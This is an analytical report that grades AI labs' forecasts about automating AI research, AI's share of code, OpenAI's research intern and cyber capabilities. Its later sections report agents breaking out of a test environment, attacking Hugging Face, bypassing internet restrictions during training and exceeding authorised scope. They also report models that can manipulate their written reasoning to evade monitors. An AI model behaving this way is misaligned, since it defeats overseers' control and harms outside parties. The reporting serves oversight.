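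Results from OpenAI are worse for both forecasts. In October, its agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of research tasks that take four to eight hours. Anthropic's path had AI by September completing 90% of engineering tasks that take a few weeks, and Greenblatt expected AI by December to succeed on most tasks that take nearly a day. OpenAI's tasks are research rather than engineering, and Anthropic's models might do better, but these differences can't easily explain such a large gap from Anthropic's path.

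The December milestone almost certainly won't be met either. METR found in its autumn investigation that people at Anthropic remained in control of research and used AI mainly as an assistant. That is very different from what we would expect at a company that had automated nearly all its research engineering.

### The tasks where AI was ahead of schedule

On one kind of work, AI was ahead even of Anthropic's path. Greenblatt had placed the ability to complete huge software projects from scratch in October or November 2026, provided that the results were easy to check. His example was rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language in another language and matching its performance. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run.)

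By March he thought AI could already do something similar. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that publicly available models could complete half of the software engineering tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. One piece of evidence was a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself.

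He also tested AI himself on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years, and spent one to two hours writing instructions for them. On each project, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program matched or beat an existing commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features.

AI does well on these projects because it can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for a very long time. A bad decision usually wastes some effort but doesn't ruin the result. The same method works less well when tests are expensive or someone has to judge whether an idea is good. On a hard AI research task, Greenblatt's system made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and it spent most of its time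 on small adjustments.

Greenblatt had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now puts the factor at around 20, says that more than 100 is plausible, and admits that his earlier estimate was a clear error. However, most AI research doesn't consist of easily checked software tasks. Training experiments are expensive, and choosing them takes judgment. He thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

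The year's events therefore give both sides some support. AI very quickly became extremely useful to Anthropic's engineers, as the company expected, but so far it is still far from replacing them, as Greenblatt expected.

### How Greenblatt has changed his forecasts

In 2025 Greenblatt wrote that if progress turned out faster than he expected but slower than the path to powerful AI by early 2027, he would expect powerful AI sooner, while Anthropic should probably expect it later. If AI had kept to that path until June, making engineers three times as fast and usually succeeding at multi-week tasks, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15%.

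In the spring he almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and the large software projects had surprised him. He also expected developers to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He had thought progress would be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

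His median date was still early 2031 for a related milestone, the point at which an AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He said in April that if Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure were true in his sense, he would move this date from five years away to about two and a half. He called on Anthropic to explain its survey and on outsiders to run better ones, since a reliable figure could change minds on both sides.

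His other predictions also tended to be too low. He expected AI companies to bring in around $100 billion a year in revenue by May 2027. In April 2026 he guessed that general-purpose AI was already earning about that much, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies.

### How much a miss would show

Suppose Anthropic meant 50%, and a reader starts out thinking that this figure and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be right. If the forecast misses, the reader should give Greenblatt's figure a 65% chance of being right, because a miss is about 1.9 times as likely at 6% as at 50%. If the forecast comes true, the reader should give Anthropic's figure an 89% chance, because a hit is about 8 times as likely at 50% as at 6%.

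A sceptic who at first gave Anthropic's figure a 20% chance of being right would lower that to 12% after a miss and raise it to 68% after a hit.

The milestones can be more informative than the final result, because the forecasts for June differed by a factor of 20 on task length. But Greenblatt wrote the milestones, and Anthropic never agreed to them. Someone at Anthropic might have expected slow progress through most of 2026, then a sudden jump once AI began to improve itself. Amodei's essays and METR's estimate suggest that this acceleration has begun, but it would have to become much stronger to produce powerful AI by July.

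Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a date at all. Greenblatt accepts that one miss shouldn't count too heavily against a 50% forecast. But he thinks the forecasters should admit that it was wrong, change their views and say what they expect next.

If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2027, Anthropic's forecast would also still imply that it will probably arrive during the current administration. If the company meant a 50% chance by mid-2027 and 80% by January 2029, the chance of arrival in the remaining year and a half would be 60% (0.30 divided by 0.50). If it meant only 25% by mid-2027, that chance would be 73%.

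## Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, by March 2026. Both dates have passed, whereas Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, made the same month, can't be proved wrong before mid-2027.

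Amodei made the prediction while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how new code should fit with existing code and whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as people still had to do such tasks, but he expected it to take those over eventually. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether the prediction came true depends on both.

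### Whose code and which code

If Amodei meant all the world's code, he was wrong by a wide margin. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions. They applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. In February 2026 METR (2026) put the share of GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) written by Claude Code at about 4%, though that covers only one company's tool.

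The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction after the six months had passed. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25% of the code that reached production, although this estimate was only a chatbot's reading of industry surveys.

Ryan Greenblatt interpreted the prediction more generously and considered only code at Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research, October 2025), he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into codebases that other employees might use, and around 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included scripts that are run once and thrown away. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

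Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was probably false in the ordinary sense, since most people who talk about code written at a company mean merged code. He also estimated the size of the error: if "three to six months" meant even odds at four and a half months, Amodei was giving the prediction roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months and a 35% chance of failing. Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which means he would have given failure slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, or just over 70%.

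Greenblatt thought AI's share of merged code at Anthropic would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic reported in its June essay that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 75% for April 2026.

Anthropic's "more than 80%" is a lower bound. The company's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code generated by ordinary software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic attributes 82 of every 100 merged lines to Claude and that ordinary software generated 8 of the other 18. Claude then wrote 82 of the 92 lines written by a person or an AI, or 89%. If the system also missed 3 of Claude's lines, the share would be 92%. Claude's share of merged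 code at Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline, or somewhat earlier.

| Whose code | Date | What counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developers on GitHub, estimated by Daniotti and colleagues | Published 2026 | Python functions | 29% |
| Anthropic, estimated by Greenblatt | October 2025 | Merged lines | About 50% |
| Anthropic, estimated by Greenblatt | October 2025 | All useful code, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% |
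| Google | April 2026 | New code | 75% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Merged lines attributed to Claude | Over 80% |

Amodei's prediction for the second date is harder to grade because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by then. Some individuals reached that point early. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). But Anthropic's figure for May doesn't show that the whole company had reached that point.

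### Amodei's defence

Amodei maintains that he was right, though his claim has narrowed. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Much of the press missed this qualification, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, which published *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

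In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said his prediction had come true "at least at some places". He recalled making it eight or nine months earlier, but he had made it eleven months earlier. His dating would put the deadline two or three months too late.

Amodei also said that people had misunderstood his prediction. He called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and listed stricter ones in order: AI writing all the lines, doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and doing all of today's tasks. He would expect demand for software engineers to fall by 90% only after that. This part of his defence is fair, because he had said in the original interview that programmers would still be needed.

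Greenblatt was less troubled by the missed date than by Amodei's failure to admit it. He pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his predictions look accurate, and advised readers not to rely much on his offhand remarks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes the opposite view of his motives. When everyone else expects something in five years, a forecaster who privately expects it within months can say "two years" and still look clever, so he gains little by giving the shorter date unless he believes it.

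Amodei could have made a bold forecast sincerely and then graded it too kindly. Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure and explain how it was measured. Anthropic largely did so in June and said its leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code.

### Why code share says little about research speed

AI can raise its share of the code without replacing any human work. An engineer who writes and merges 100 lines a day might have AI add 900 lines of charts and minor tidying that nobody would have paid a person to write. AI would then write 90% of the code and the engineer would merge ten times as much, but the important work would go no faster. For this reason, Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive as before.

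Patel made a similar point when he told Amodei that compilers already write all the lines of software, in the sense that they produce the instructions a computer runs. Amodei agreed that lines of code and productivity were different things. He guessed that coding models were giving an overall speedup of 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. By his account, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code while the speedup was still small.

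Anthropic has since published two measures of output. The first, the number of lines of code a typical engineer merges per day, stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic thinks this increase overstates the gain in productivity.

The eightfold rise also suggests that the company's figure for Claude's share of code is too low. If up to 20% of the lines are not Claude's, those lines could amount to 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024 (0.2 × 8). Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did then, so Claude or other software presumably produced some of those lines.

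The second measure is the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview that Greenblatt doubted. It was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI. The poll asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because of METR's research on how people misjudge the effects of AI.

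### METR's trial and later findings

From February to June 2025, around the time Amodei made his prediction, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

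Soon afterwards, METR (2025) explained that it considered the second result much more robust than the first. The slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects very well, and METR suspected that it might not hold more widely. When Patel raised the trial, Amodei replied that the benefit within Anthropic was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and could see the results in its new models. But the developers in the trial had also felt sure they were faster, and a new model doesn't show how long it would have taken to build without AI.

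METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

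METR has since used other methods, which suggest larger gains but are less rigorous. METR (2026) examined records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the tool cut the time this work took by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give to AI.

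In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median reported speedup was 3 times, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed and the same ratio applied to them, their fourfold estimate would correspond to 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value.

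Even the lower answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that it slowed developers down. The respondents and the trial's developers did different work, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and that they ask managers, who may judge it more objectively.

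### Two studies of what happens to the extra code

One software company's experience comes close to a direct test of how a 90% share affects output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review before merging) they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

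Some of that increase may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of 14 to 18% from adopting AI, though they think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people gain experience. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

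The engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features rose along with the total. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Anthropic reports the same pressure on human reviewers and now has Claude check every proposed change. It estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

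*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces what became of the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
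|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions of software) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do in later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They also found more new apps overall across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Their data come mostly from public projects and leave out much of the software companies write for internal use, including the code behind AI research. Counting releases also misses any improvement in what each release contains.

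## OpenAI's research intern and automated AI researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI set its first deadline for an automated researcher, which it wanted for safety work. It formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human level to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

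The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the other members into different groups. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. The team's four-year deadline is July 2027, but because OpenAI disbanded the team, missing it would be poor evidence of how hard the problem is.

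### How the description of the intern changed

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two new dates, this time for AI research in general. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in a livestream that it was "plausible" for the company to have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, sounded more definite, though he warned that the dates might be quite wrong. The Information reported the next day that he expected AI to do intern-level research by the first date and more advanced research by the second.

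"Intern" is a vague standard. A human research intern often spends a whole summer on one project, and some interns need far more help than others. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI was planning an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days. When OpenAI declared success on 6 September, it defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

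The September definition keeps the task length from March but drops the word "autonomous," so it allows for a researcher to check in every hour and keep an agent on course through a three-day task. It also doesn't give a success rate.

### What OpenAI measured

The figure that attracted most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 24.8 hours from its agents for every eight hours that people worked. Agent hours can exceed human hours because researchers often run several agents at once, and those agents can start others.

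The ratio measures activity, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end add as much to it as eight hours spent repairing a failed training run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrongly described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. On the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

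By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agent output for a typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. Staff were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company had also acquired much more computing power. One internal team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems and spent the time on other improvements. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures.

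OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded at each task and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A one-line correction counts the same as rescuing a failing task, so this figure doesn't measure how much work people did.

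OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks that take a person a few days, but the longest tasks it discusses in its September text take one working day. Extending the curves fitted to its November success rates to 24 hours of work gives rough estimates of 4% in March and 18% in October for unaided success on a three-day task. That is a large improvement, but an intern with the October success rate would still need a lot of supervision.

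### Naam's 15 minutes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that AI was much further from automating research than benchmarks suggested. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He put their 80% time horizon at about 15 minutes for January to July, with similar results for July alone.

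Naam compared this with two much higher figures. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index gave GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about 4 hours on METR's scale, 16 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario had predicted 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long. He acknowledged that the tasks differ and that the comparison is not like for like. His November estimate was 16 minutes, so the horizon had hardly changed by October.

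Naam argues that fully automated research would require AI to string together a great many tasks reliably. But the 15-minute figure is a poor guide to how agents do on long tasks. Suppose each quarter of an hour succeeded 86% of the time, independently of the others. A task of 5.7 hours has about 23 such steps, so agents would finish only 3% of them:

0.86²³ ≈ 0.03

OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and 35% in October. They did better on long tasks than expected from their results on short ones. They may be catching many of their own mistakes, or their failures may be concentrated in tasks they had little chance of finishing from the start.

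Requests that nobody could fulfil also make an 80% standard harder to meet. If, hypothetically, 10% of requests were impossible, agents would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's November adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests partly corrects for this. Changes in what researchers delegate are harder to correct for, and could hide some of the agents' improvement or exaggerate it. OpenAI warned that some of the gains it reported in November may come from such changes.

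Other commentators disagree about what data like these imply. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view with that of Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and Patel says that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He expects models working with the same persistence to find many easy improvements in AI. Naam also expects superhuman results in mathematics, but his reason is that computers can check proofs almost perfectly, which they can't do for most AI research.

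In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months ago because of what OpenAI and Anthropic were saying about their progress. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam's data cover less than a year, so he could be right about the agents' reliability in October and still be wrong about 2027.

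### A target that OpenAI graded itself

OpenAI can fairly say that it met the target as it defined it. Whether a forecast came true is less clear, because the company stated the same date as a possibility (Altman), an expectation (Pachocki) and a goal (the September post). Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured the result and announced it. It also points out how much the definition limits the claim by specifying well-defined tasks, a human in charge and a few days of work.

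The bigger problem is that OpenAI doesn't say how often a system must succeed, or with how little help, to count as an intern. Its agents were already finishing some day-long tasks unaided in March, so OpenAI might have met a lenient standard six months earlier. It would still not meet a standard that required agents to complete most two-day tasks on their own. To make the March 2028 target testable, OpenAI could choose a sample of projects in advance, set the required success rate and the number of interventions allowed, and let outsiders decide whether the results are good enough.

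OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that make its agents look less independent than the word "researcher" suggests. Naam and other sceptics rely on those figures, and Naam considers OpenAI the most transparent of the leading companies.

OpenAI's separate forecast about scientific results was probably too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In September 2026, it reported an AI-generated proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations for fluid flow. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would be far more than a very small discovery, and it would show that AI can be years ahead of its developer's expectations in one field while still needing frequent help with research tasks in another.

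### An outside test with unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding ability than the one in OpenAI's definition. The test used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent received each question without the paper and had six days to produce publishable work. It had $3,000 to spend on the underlying model, further credits for AI chips, and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

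Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They chose it because anonymous conference review is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that assessed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those that are accepted. By contrast, the researchers who wrote an unpublished paper have spent months on its question, and the agent can't look up the answer.

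The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours and more than half of their model budget left.

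Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. They also ignored instructions, including the paper's length limit.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that some of the researchers are known for their scepticism about rapid self-improvement, which is why they recruited collaborators with other views. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human ones, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the rejections.

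To check whether poor supporting software had held the agents back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, and found nearly all the same failures. They have not yet reported results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the study.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim about the intern, because an open research question is not a well-defined task. The agents did complete the engineering, which is closer to what OpenAI says its system can do. In July the company advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this. The failures matter more for the 2028 forecast, because an automated researcher would have to recognise when a line of work is failing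 and choose a better one.

### From intern to researcher

OpenAI's post describes the 2028 system as working under human supervision to advance AI and its alignment. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions. According to Heaven, Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", with AI that works indefinitely and coherently, as people do. A system could meet the first description well before it met the other two.

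On current trends, agents would still need a lot of help in March 2028. The curves fitted to OpenAI's success rates give a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. After another 17 months it would be about 23 hours:

2.2 × 2^(17/5) ≈ 23

OpenAI's agents would then finish half of three-day tasks on their own, which would make them closer to a dependable intern than to a research laboratory. The horizon would have to double about every 2.75 months to reach one month of work by the deadline. The trend is based on only two dates, so it is a rough guide.

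AI will also have to improve at the kinds of work where it now does worst. OpenAI's November figures vary widely by task:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) provides the figures for technical questions and training environments. An agent that watches a training run overnight and reports a fault can be very useful, but it has not decided why the run was worth starting. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

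People also still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, attributed every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said one of their ideas worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

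These are recollections from a few employees, and ideas that emerge in conversation are hard to credit to either the person or the model. Even so, the change between two models released less than three months apart suggests that people may not keep their advantage in judgment for long. One researcher told OpenAI that they had no confidence that people would keep their lead. Others complained that agents lacked taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

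In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's members to keep the best coding agents for three months. If that answer is accurate, six people with agents do about as much work as ten without them, so AI multiplies a team's labour by about 1.7. This is close to Ryan Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.6 for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the survey question was hypothetical.

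In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. That comparison resembles the definition of the High level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The newsletter The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that the company has now placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level.

### Whether safety pauses will delay 2028

OpenAI has slowed some of its work since the summer for safety reasons. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

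Such measures may do little to slow a company as a whole, as a second set of restrictions shows. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop because far more chips were already assigned to those models.

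However, a chip moved to a weaker model may contribute less to meeting the 2028 target than one used on the best model. If developing an automated researcher requires long training runs on the most capable systems, restrictions on those systems could delay it even if total computing use barely changes.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

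So far the delays look short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within seven weeks of the start of October. After the September announcement, its researchers' median daily AI use rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. The September post came about 78 weeks before March 2028, so four more two-week pauses would take up only about a tenth of that time.

A longer slowdown is possible, and Pachocki wants one. In his essay "An Alien Mind", published the day OpenAI declared the intern finished, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less reliable because models can manipulate that text or complete complex tasks without it.

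He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. He also sees a strong reason to keep training smarter models quickly, because people may need them to build defences against other AI. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 target, outsiders will need to know how much computing power it held back, and for how long, to tell a deliberate delay from a technical failure. OpenAI published such figures for August.

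## Forecasts for cyber security, biology and other sensitive fields

OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned about what AI would soon be able to do outside AI research, mainly in cyber security and biology. In cyber security, AI improved faster than several of the forecasts implied. In biology, the largest laboratory trial so far found less benefit from AI than experts had predicted, although it tested only novices using models from mid-2025.

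### OpenAI's cyber security warnings

On 10 December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model" could reach the High level for cyber security in its safety framework. A model at that level can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. As evidence, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites scores on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in breaking into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to keep improving. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it thought much of the change came from the models' growing ability to work alone for long periods.

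In February 2026, about two months after the warning, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High. The warning was useful, but it is hard to score as a forecast because it had no date or probability. OpenAI was planning as though every model might be dangerous, so no single model could have proved it wrong. Its prediction of further progress could have been wrong, but it held up.

The public had much less notice of the next level, Critical, which the December warning didn't mention. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026, after evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model. It announced this the next day and designated Astra as Critical 25 days later, on 1 September, about seven months after the first High model. OpenAI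 had published its warning about High before it had such a model, whereas its announcement about Critical reported early test results for a model it had already built.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

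### How soon others would match Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to a group of organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The length of the group's head start depended on how soon other developers would have a similar model.

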